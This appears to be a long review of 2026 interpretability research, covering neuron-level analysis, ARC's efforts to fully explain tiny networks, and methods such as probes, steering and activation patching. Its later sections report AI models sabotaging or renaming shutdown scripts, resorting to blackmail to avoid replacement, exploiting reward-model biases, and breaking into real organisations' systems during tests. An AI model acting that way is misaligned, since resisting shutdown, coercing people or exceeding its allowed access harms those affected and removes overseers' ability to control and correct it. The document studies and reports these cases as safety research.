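Some researchers now think the field was wrong to abandon neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in MLP layers are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. If circuits made of neurons are no more complicated than circuits made of those features, researchers may be able to do without the autoencoder and avoid the error it introduces.

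Cammarata makes the broadest case. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counted each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% or so had two related functions, and researchers did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

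Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and better-designed networks. Researchers first studied these problems in the image model InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Other neurons seem confusing until someone watches them develop. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

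Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

Other teams have tested parts of it in ways that rely less on such judgements. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about password-cracking software and about who wrote the Gospels. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the fourth evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts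 at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written description of a neuron can predict what it does. Working with Cammarata at Goodfire, they had AI agents run experiments on a Qwen model and write the descriptions. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. In a more informative test, the researchers switched a neuron off and put in activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, the predictions undid 73% of the damage that restoring the real activations would have undone.

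The same team found that most activations matter little. The model they studied is a mixture of experts, which sends each word to a few groups of neurons and leaves the others idle. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

That result came from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether it holds more widely. The study covered 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in error. Within each of the four families of ordinary models that it tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they have so many more neurons that the number they needed for each token, a word or part of a word, went up:

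| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also found that the Goodfire result looks less impressive when the test includes a group of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched and that processes every word. The model then needs 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same limit, or about 18% if researchers choose them by the original rule.

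These numbers are compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. Even if it is true, someone who wanted to explain everything behind one token from the largest Gemma 3 model would have to work out how up to 286,000 labelled neurons relate to one another. A single behaviour may involve far fewer, since the 2.9% limit covers everything the model does to predict ordinary text.

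Readable neurons also wouldn't make the rest of the network readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Information needs to be compressed much more there than in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If Linsefors is right, researchers could know what each neuron does and still have trouble reading the information that passes between them.

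### A network with 432 parameters

These studies use different standards of success, and researchers have not agreed on one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the search for mechanisms in trained networks as "largely a qualitative science" and notes that researchers don't share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a strict definition of an explanation. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) defines an explanation of a model as a calculation of how well the model performs, derived from its weights and structure. Running the model on many examples and counting its mistakes doesn't qualify, because that measures performance without explaining it.

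In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for anyone seeking full explanations. The family ARC has studied longest consists of models that take a short list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters, but failed.

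ARC succeeded with the smallest model, which has 10 parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers. The model's output is made of flat pieces, like a sheet of paper with several folds, and ARC worked out from the weights where each fold lies. The model makes mistakes only in a very thin wedge of inputs where the two numbers are almost equal. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate. This calculation took only a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas estimating the rate by testing the model would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

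Hilton also measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. The unit is the bit, and one bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads. In the 10-parameter model, for example, two quantities have to be nearly equal, which would be very unlikely if the weights were random. Such coincidences total about 40 bits. Training selects some sets of weights over others, and Hilton thinks it plausibly did about 40 bits of selection here. If so, training accounts for every coincidence in the explanation.

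Checking every piece this way soon becomes impractical, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter model, which reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The researchers learned enough to build a model by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain parts of it. One group of neurons keeps track of the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one position left out. The researchers again used the idea to design a model by hand, this one with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But they couldn't calculate the trained model's 95.3% accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could estimate it by running examples. Hilton would consider a method that could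 do this a major research breakthrough.

Readers who took up the challenge made some progress. One found a formula that closely predicts the activity of four neurons from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula does not explain how the model stores the position of the second-largest number. Another reader reduced much of the computation to simpler steps, but did not derive the model's accuracy from its weights.

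*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a contest that ARC has since opened on a related problem. Contestants receive a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and must estimate its average output from its weights. The later rounds have a total prize pool of at least $100,000. The networks' weights are random, so there is no learned mechanism to discover. A winning method might help with trained networks, but it wouldn't by itself explain the one with 432 parameters.

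ARC's standard is demanding, and someone who only wants to know roughly how the model works may already be satisfied. But GPT-2 small has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters as this model, and current language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list. A full explanation of such a language model would have to cover this ability along with everything else it does.

### Could some explanations take too long to compute?

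Computer scientists have also proved how hard certain explanations are to find. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied sufficient sets of inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient for one decision if fixing those inputs guarantees the decision, whatever the other inputs are. It is sufficient for the whole model if this holds for every decision the model could make.

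Let f be a model whose inputs are all yes or no, x the case to be explained, and S a set of inputs. S is sufficient for x if f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every z, where the inputs in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z. S is sufficient for the model if this holds for every x and every z.

A set of inputs can be sufficient for one decision without being sufficient for the whole model. Take a linear model, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and lends to anyone with at least 4. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor has 5 points. The job and savings are sufficient for this decision, because a guarantor could only raise the total. They aren't sufficient for the model, because an applicant with a job and no savings gets the loan only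 with a guarantor. Each of the three inputs can change some decision, so only the full set is sufficient for the model.

For one applicant, a computer can find the smallest sufficient set quickly. It ranks the inputs by how far each could move the total toward the opposite decision, then fixes the highest-ranked ones until the rest can no longer reverse the decision. To explain the whole model, it has to check whether each input ever matters, which it does if some combination of the other inputs puts the total just short of the threshold. With 50 inputs, there are more than 500 trillion such combinations to consider for each input.

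There may be shortcuts for particular models, but Bassan and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in which a single counterexample proves the answer is no. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs.

Bassan and colleagues found that, for neural networks, explaining one decision is harder than explaining the whole model. A single decision can have an enormous number of different minimal sufficient sets of inputs, and finding the smallest means searching through them. The whole model has only one minimal set, made up of every input that ever makes a difference. For a chatbot, that set would probably include nearly every word of the prompt, so finding it would reveal very little about how the chatbot works.

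These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every model (if P ≠ NP), but they don't show that any particular trained model is hard to explain. The hard linear models need weights with very many digits. If the bank used 50 inputs worth at most 10 whole points each, there would be at most 501 possible totals, and a computer could tabulate them instantly. Trained networks may also have a structure that makes them easier to explain than the worst case, although the one with 432 parameters shows that even a tiny trained network can be hard to explain.

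The results also do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. An AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Some hard problems therefore take less time than researchers had thought, but if P ≠ NP, there is still no fast algorithm that solves every case of a coNP-complete problem.

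Approximate answers can take much less computation than exact ones. Bassan and colleagues also consider how often a decision stays the same when some inputs are fixed and the others vary. Counting every combination exactly may be infeasible, but 10,000 random trials will usually give the proportion to within one percentage point. That is enough for many questions about a model's typical behaviour, but not for a developer who needs to rule out a failure that occurs once in a million cases, which 10,000 trials would miss about 99% of the time.

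## How is a question turned into a study?

Researchers who plan to answer only a few questions must first decide what they want the answers for. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has published its procedure, from choosing a goal to checking an answer.

### From a goal to an answer

The team begins with a goal, which it calls a North Star, that is narrower than "make AI safe" but would clearly help. Suppose the broad aim is to catch an AI system that is scheming against the people who run it. One project's goal could be to find hidden aims in powerful future models, and another's could be to tell when such models are lying. These goals lead to different experiments.

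The researchers then choose a proxy task for the goal. For hidden aims, one group can train a known aim into a model, and a second group that doesn't know the aim can try to find it. For lying, researchers can collect cases in which current models give false answers without being told to, for example about whether they faked a test, and check whether a detector catches them. The second proxy takes more preparation because researchers first have to show that the model was deceiving someone and not just mistaken.

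The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would change their view of how close the goal is. The accuracy of sparse autoencoders failed this test. A proxy can also be too easy. A lie detector that catches only open admissions in the chain of thought, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a collection of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for that success under which the method would fail at the real goal. For example, the detector might be responding to the word "lie", which researchers could check by deleting the admissions and running it again.

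Researchers can add conditions that make a proxy more like the goal. To imitate studying a model more capable than its overseers, they might let only a weaker model read its outputs. Some goals have no good proxy yet. Future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and the DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in them. But the team doesn't know what those models will look like, and in such cases it usually prefers to wait.

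Once it has a proxy, the team tries the quickest methods first. These include changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe, steering, and prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team suggests spending a few days on such methods before trying more elaborate ones, because they yield more insight for the time spent, and more complex methods have more settings to choose and more places for bugs. Which methods are quick depends on the tools a team already has. For example, a laboratory that has built software to trace circuits in its model can use circuit tracing as a routine first step.

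Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, agrees that no single method is best but would choose between them differently. In the proposed system, an AI agent would evaluate several methods at once, predict the side effects of each, and pick the one that corrects the model's error with the least damage. The proposal is a research agenda, so it has no results yet to compare with the rule of first trying methods that need few resources.

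A quick method can produce a convincing wrong answer, so researchers need several competing hypotheses. In *Model Incrimination*, which studies how to tell whether a model misbehaved on purpose, researchers first read the chain of thought to collect possible motives, then change the model's environment to see which of them matter. If an unfaithful chain of thought suggests a false motive, the second step should rule it out. A real motive missing from the chain of thought is a bigger problem, because researchers may not think to test for it.

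Each hypothesis has to yield a prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, researchers who think a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can predict that removing that direction will make the model comply. DeepMind advises them to state the prediction in terms of what the model does rather than in the tool's vocabulary. Finding that steering along a direction for flattery makes the model agree with more false statements is stronger evidence than finding a dictionary entry that seems to represent flattery and has some effect on the output. Someone who has never heard of sparse autoencoders could check the first finding. If the goal is to understand a behaviour, a prediction like this can serve as the proxy task.

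Finally, researchers compare the result with a simpler baseline. This is essential if they claim to have a better method. If they claim to have understood a behaviour, they mainly need predictions that come true, but a baseline still helps to show that an effect is real. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers tested whether models that accept images would refuse more harmful requests after a direction associated with the image was subtracted. Any large disturbance might have had the same effect, so they also subtracted random directions of the same size. These left scores within 0.014 of the unmodified model's on every benchmark, so the improvement came from the chosen direction.

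### Focused and exploratory projects

A focused project starts from the goal and keeps to it. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues worked this way in 2025 when they developed concept-ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, and the model can learn the wrong lesson if the training examples share a feature unrelated to the task. If the correct answer in every example is also the longest, the model could learn to give correct answers or long ones, since both would fit the data equally well. Developers can often fix this by adding better examples. But a very capable model might learn to behave well only when it detects hints that it is in training, and developers may be unable to remove every hint.

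The goal was therefore to control what a model learns when developers can't remove the misleading cue. In the proxy task, every training example contained the cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They kept this task while trying several datasets and several methods that failed. One failed method removed the unwanted concept from the gradients, the signals that determine how training adjusts each weight. They succeeded by removing the concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning. The model could no longer use the concept to fit the examples, so it had to learn another way.

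CAFT can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. This is real progress on the proxy because the training data stayed the same. In its companion post, Google DeepMind is more cautious about using these methods on commercial models. Enough training pressure will break any of them, and a developer would have to change its training software considerably to use them. The methods also have to compete with collecting better data, which the team considers an extremely strong baseline. The team is most hopeful about cases where a modest push is enough to make a model learn one solution instead of another.

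A related method, preventative steering, adds the direction for the unwanted concept during training and leaves it out afterwards. The direction already produces the concept's effect, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it.

Exploratory projects start from curiosity, without a proxy task. DeepMind recommends beginning where useful findings are likely, for example with reasoning models or a real model that has behaved badly, and is wary of tiny models because they may have quirks of their own. The team sets a time limit in advance, usually two weeks, and reviews its findings every few days. When the time runs out, it looks for a proxy task that would show whether its ideas are right. If it can't find one, DeepMind advises moving on or extending the project once with a new limit.

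Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin used this approach to study what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions, word by word, with those of a base model without this training. The predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks, or goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model could also backtrack fairly well. Perhaps it already had the skill but lacked a way to detect when to use it. To test this, the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

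Some projects set a goal but leave it open to change. The DeepMind team did this when it searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for odd behaviour, and it reports that the work was much less productive before it had a goal.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic explores more freely. Lindsey told DeepMind that objective tasks are useful for validating a finding at the end but not particularly helpful before that. One project Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a definite aim, and found that the main direction along which the model's activations varied seemed to correspond to the Assistant. This finally gave them something to test, such as whether holding a model at the Assistant end of that direction makes it harder to trick into breaking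 its rules. DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the beginning.

Lindsey's team is often among the first to examine a new model's internals, so an open-ended search has a good chance of finding something. DeepMind thinks this advantage and the team's good judgement about which leads to follow justify looser limits, but doubts that many other researchers are in the same position. It also accepts longer limits for research that gives slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of network.

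### Which tool fits which question?

Both kinds of project need a tool that can answer the question. Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's three levels (observation, experiment, and rerunning a single case with one change) to check whether claims about models go beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Loose wording may explain much of this. For example, researchers often write that a model "encodes" a concept when they have shown only that a probe can detect it.

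The table gives the most that researchers can conclude from a positive result with each tool.

| Question | Tool | What a positive result licenses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the information present? | Probe | A classifier can read the information from these activations. |
| Does it cause the behaviour? | Steering | Pushing activations along this direction changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. |
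| | Ablation | Removing this direction or part changes the behaviour on the prompts tested. |
| | Activation patching | These activations carry some of the difference between the two prompts. |
| What in the prompt triggers it? | Prompt edits | This edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. |
| | Resampling | Reaching this point in the reasoning changes the chance of the outcome. |
| What did training change? | Comparing two models | The models differ in this way on the inputs tested. |
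| What should we be asking? | Sparse autoencoder | This dictionary entry tends to be active on texts of this kind. |
| | Jacobian lens | Activations like this one tend, on average, to make the model likelier to say this word. |

### A direction in two dimensions

Probes, steering and ablation can all use the same direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a model's activations average (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The simplest way to find a direction for harmfulness is to subtract one average from the other and divide by the length of the result:

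v = (m₁ − m₀) / |m₁ − m₀|

Here m₁ is the harmful average and m₀ is the harmless one. Their difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives v = (1, 0). Researchers call v a difference-of-means direction.

The projection of a new activation h measures how far it lies along the direction:

p = h · v

The dot means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the products. For an activation of (2.5, 4), the projection is 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5. The two averages have projections of 3 and 1, so a natural threshold is 2, halfway between them. Since 2.5 is above 2, this simple probe classifies the request as harmful.

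The probe ignores the second number, 4, although both groups average 1. The request may be quite unlike the examples used to find the direction, and if so, the probe's accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to whether it is right here. Even an accurate probe doesn't identify the direction the model itself uses, because many directions can separate the same two groups.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

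h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. With α = −1, the activation (2.5, 4) becomes (1.5, 4), which is below the threshold. This change guarantees that the probe will classify the request as harmless, so the experiment tests whether the model, which refused the original request, now answers it. If it does, researchers have found a way to control the refusal. Joshi and colleagues want more evidence before concluding that the model uses the direction to represent harmfulness, because the direction may mix several concepts. One useful check is whether the direction also works on other kinds of text.

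Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

In the example, (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4). All requests now have the same projection, so the model can't use this direction to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. But a projection of 0 is lower than even the harmless average of 1. Such activations may be rare in normal use, so if the model's behaviour changes, the unusual value might be responsible. Researchers can instead set the projection to its average, which is 2 if the groups are equally large. The example then becomes (2, 4). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averages slightly more principled than zeros, because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

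A concept may also involve several directions. If they are at right angles to one another, researchers can subtract the projection onto each. CAFT does this during training to remove unwanted concepts from activations. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) applies the projection formula to gradients to find out how the part along a steering direction affects what a model learns.

### How much does a patch restore?

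To measure the effect of a patch, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare three runs. The clean run might use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt with one part's activations copied from the clean run. In each run, they take the model's score for "Paris" and subtract its score for "Rome". They can then calculate how much of the effect the patch restored:

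share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the results are 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the share is (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.7.

Another part might also restore 0.7, for instance by passing on the first part's result, so a share of 0.7 doesn't mean that a part produces 70% of the effect. The share can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. A patched result of 5 would give 1.2, because the patch would push the model further towards "Paris" than the clean prompt did.

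Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and check whether the behaviour is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether the overwritten activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour. They call the original procedure denoising, which tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to restore it.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose part C gives the right answer only if parts A and B both send it the right signal. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the answer, because B's signal is still wrong, but corrupting A alone makes the answer wrong. Now suppose C needs only one correct signal. Restoring A alone is enough to fix the answer, but corrupting A alone does no harm, because B still works. In either case, someone who ran only one of the tests could conclude that A doesn't matter. Networks that repair themselves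 resemble the second case. Joshi and colleagues also recommend running both tests, but they argue that claiming a part was necessary in a particular case requires further assumptions about what stays fixed.

Patching results depend on the corrupted prompt. Replacing "The Colosseum" with "The Louvre" shows where the model handles the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one shows where it handles the language. Patching won't reveal parts of the model that treat both prompts alike. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name. In tests on GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the strongest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with a swapped name. They recommend swapping, because noise may disrupt the model's normal workings.

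Swapping activations requires a suitable pair of inputs. Researchers who study reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often have one already, because each example in their data contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, can instead set activations to zero when no such pair is available.

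### Triggers and the effects of training

Researchers can often find what triggers a behaviour without looking inside the model. In one experiment from *Why did my model do that*, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money and came across a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by raising concerns in the email. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%, which confirmed that the material was the trigger. The rate fell to 35% when they removed only the ethical content, and to about 3% when they removed several possible reasons together.

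Ethical concerns were therefore the largest reason but not the only one. One reason can also hide another, much as part B hid the importance of part A. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% after the researchers had removed several other reasons. The researchers also warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. For example, deleting a passage about human rights also makes a document shorter and may make it seem less serious. If several ways of deleting the passage have the same effect, these side effects are less likely to be the cause.

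Editing the prompt doesn't show which step in a long chain of thought mattered. Google DeepMind's companion post recommends resampling, in which researchers keep the first part of the reasoning and have the model write the rest again many times. To measure how much one sentence matters, they might resample 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer 40 times in the first set and 75 times in the second, the sentence raised the chance of a right answer by about 35 percentage points. With so few runs, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

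To learn what training changed, researchers can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. This can reveal changes that no existing test covers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) examines two approaches, one that uses sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between the models and one that has a language model describe the differences in plain words. The language-model approach was competitive and is simpler, so it makes sense to try it first.

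The dictionary entries that changed most may not be the ones that matter. OpenAI looked for entries that could steer a misaligned model back towards good behaviour. It found fewer of them when it ranked entries by change in activation than when it ranked them by attribution, which estimates how much an entry contributes to the output. It also steered with random entries to see how large an effect to expect by chance. Finding out which part of training caused a change would still require another experiment, such as training a copy of the model without some of the data.

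### Finding something to ask

The DeepMind team thinks sparse autoencoders are most useful when researchers have only a strange output and no idea what to compare it with. Once researchers know which concept they want to study, the team thinks collecting examples of it works better. Joshi and colleagues add that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A researcher who finds a dictionary entry for sarcasm has a good reason to investigate sarcasm, but hasn't shown that the model treats it as a separate concept.

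A newer tool for finding questions is the Jacobian lens, which appeared in July 2026 with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*. For an activation in the middle of a model, the lens lists the words that such an activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later in the text.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how to build it. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in one layer's activations would alter the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at every later one. The result for a single prompt depends on how the model is using a concept there, so they average over many positions in a thousand prompts:

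J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

In this formula, h is an activation at the chosen layer, and h_final is the final layer's activation at the same or a later position. J is a grid of numbers, each of which gives the average change in one number of h_final per unit of change in one number of h. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the step that the model normally uses to choose a word:

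lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into a score for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words with the highest proportions form the list.

The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out J, as if all layers represented information in the same way. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to show why J helps. The model looks up "basketball" when it processes "Jordan", before the sentence mentions sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come later, and the Jacobian lens accounts for later words.

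When Anthropic applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words it listed suggested that the model had noticed a bug in some code and had recognised suspicious search results as an attack. For another model, which Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that scored it, the list included "reward" and "bias". However, the lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

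Nanda expects the lens to be about as useful as sparse autoencoders. It will probably miss more of the important concepts but should produce fewer unimportant ones. It also takes fewer resources to build. Nanda and two junior researchers made one for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters using only 25 prompts.

Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less clearly useful for confirming them. A reader of the review tested the lens as a detector on a model that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a word-count method scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the margin the reader had set in advance.

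Some of the noise comes from positions in the text that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into groups and calculates a separate J for each. It then combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor lists. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

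Researchers still need another tool to test what either lens suggests. For example, if "fake" appears on the list while a model reads an email, they can remove the details that make the email look fake and see whether the model acts differently.

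## Why did the model do that?

A model that plants a security flaw may be scheming or confused, and Google DeepMind argues that the two causes call for different responses. If the model was scheming, its developer should warn others and look for a thorough fix. The developer will also need rigorous evidence to justify drastic action. If the model was confused, the developer should still take precautions, but clearer instructions may solve most of the problem.

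### Shutdown and unfinished work

AI researchers have predicted for decades that capable systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown, because a system that is off can't finish its task. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) tested this by interrupting models with a shutdown warning partway through a series of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro also resisted, but less often.

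*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), Google DeepMind's study of Gemini's resistance to shutdown, used an environment modelled on Palisade's published transcripts. The shutdown warning came with the third problem, but the model had to hand in all its answers at the end, so a model that allowed the shutdown would never hand them in.

The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance, so the two groups' figures aren't comparable. By the researchers' count, Gemini complied in 7% of episodes, but not all the others involved sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script. When the prompt warned that a shutdown message might come and ordered the model to comply, compliance rose to 84%. In some of the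 remaining episodes, Gemini tried to rename the script or remove its permission to run.

Gemini's chain of thought suggested why it failed to comply. Whenever it did so after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 33% of the non-compliant episodes without the advance warning and 89% of those with it, Gemini also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

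Besides settling which order came first and threatening Gemini with deletion, the researchers tried sending the shutdown order only after Gemini had finished the maths, so that no unfinished task conflicted with it. They ran 1,000 episodes in each condition:

| Condition | Gemini complied |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Order to comply takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
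| Same priority, but the shutdown also wipes and replaces the model | 100% |
| Shutdown order comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time, over 500 episodes each.

The final condition is the most informative because it removes the unfinished task without making the instructions clearer. A model that valued its own survival would lose as much by shutting down after finishing the maths as before. The priority instruction is a less clear test, since an instruction strong enough to settle a conflict might also override a wish to survive.

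The true failure rate could still be about 0.3% even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified environment. The threat of deletion may also not have been believable, because Gemini's reasoning showed signs of treating the environment as a simulation. They conclude only that this environment provides little evidence of a survival drive, and leave open whether Gemini has one.

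### Palisade's reply

Palisade also tried clearer prompts in follow-up work, but some models kept resisting. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's environment, Palisade's prompts worked less well than the pair's own, so the wording probably accounts for part of the difference. Palisade later reported more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Obedience depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

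Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard this sensitivity as evidence against a robust drive to survive, which shouldn't depend on the wording. They accept that both groups' results are compatible with a mild drive, which the environment is too noisy to measure. The title of Palisade's paper also attributes the behavior to unfinished tasks, so the two groups agree on much of the explanation.

That explanation may still be worrying. A reader of the DeepMind study argued that Gemini probably worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and complied only because explicit orders mattered more. The same reasoning could lead a more capable model to seek power in pursuit of almost any task, and nobody can forbid every harmful step in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that a model which resists shutdown only for the sake of its current task is much safer than one that protects itself whatever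 the task, because a developer can tell it that human control always comes first. But the prompt that worked mentioned shutdown explicitly, and the researcher doubted that a general order to follow the user's intent would have been enough, because the model had misjudged what the user wanted.

Unfinished work can't explain every case. In an Anthropic experiment, models resorted to blackmail when a company planned to replace them. Most still did so when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them the replacement shared their goals. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

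### Attacks on real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the internet they were using was simulated. If the models were simply mistaken, the remedy was to secure the test network.

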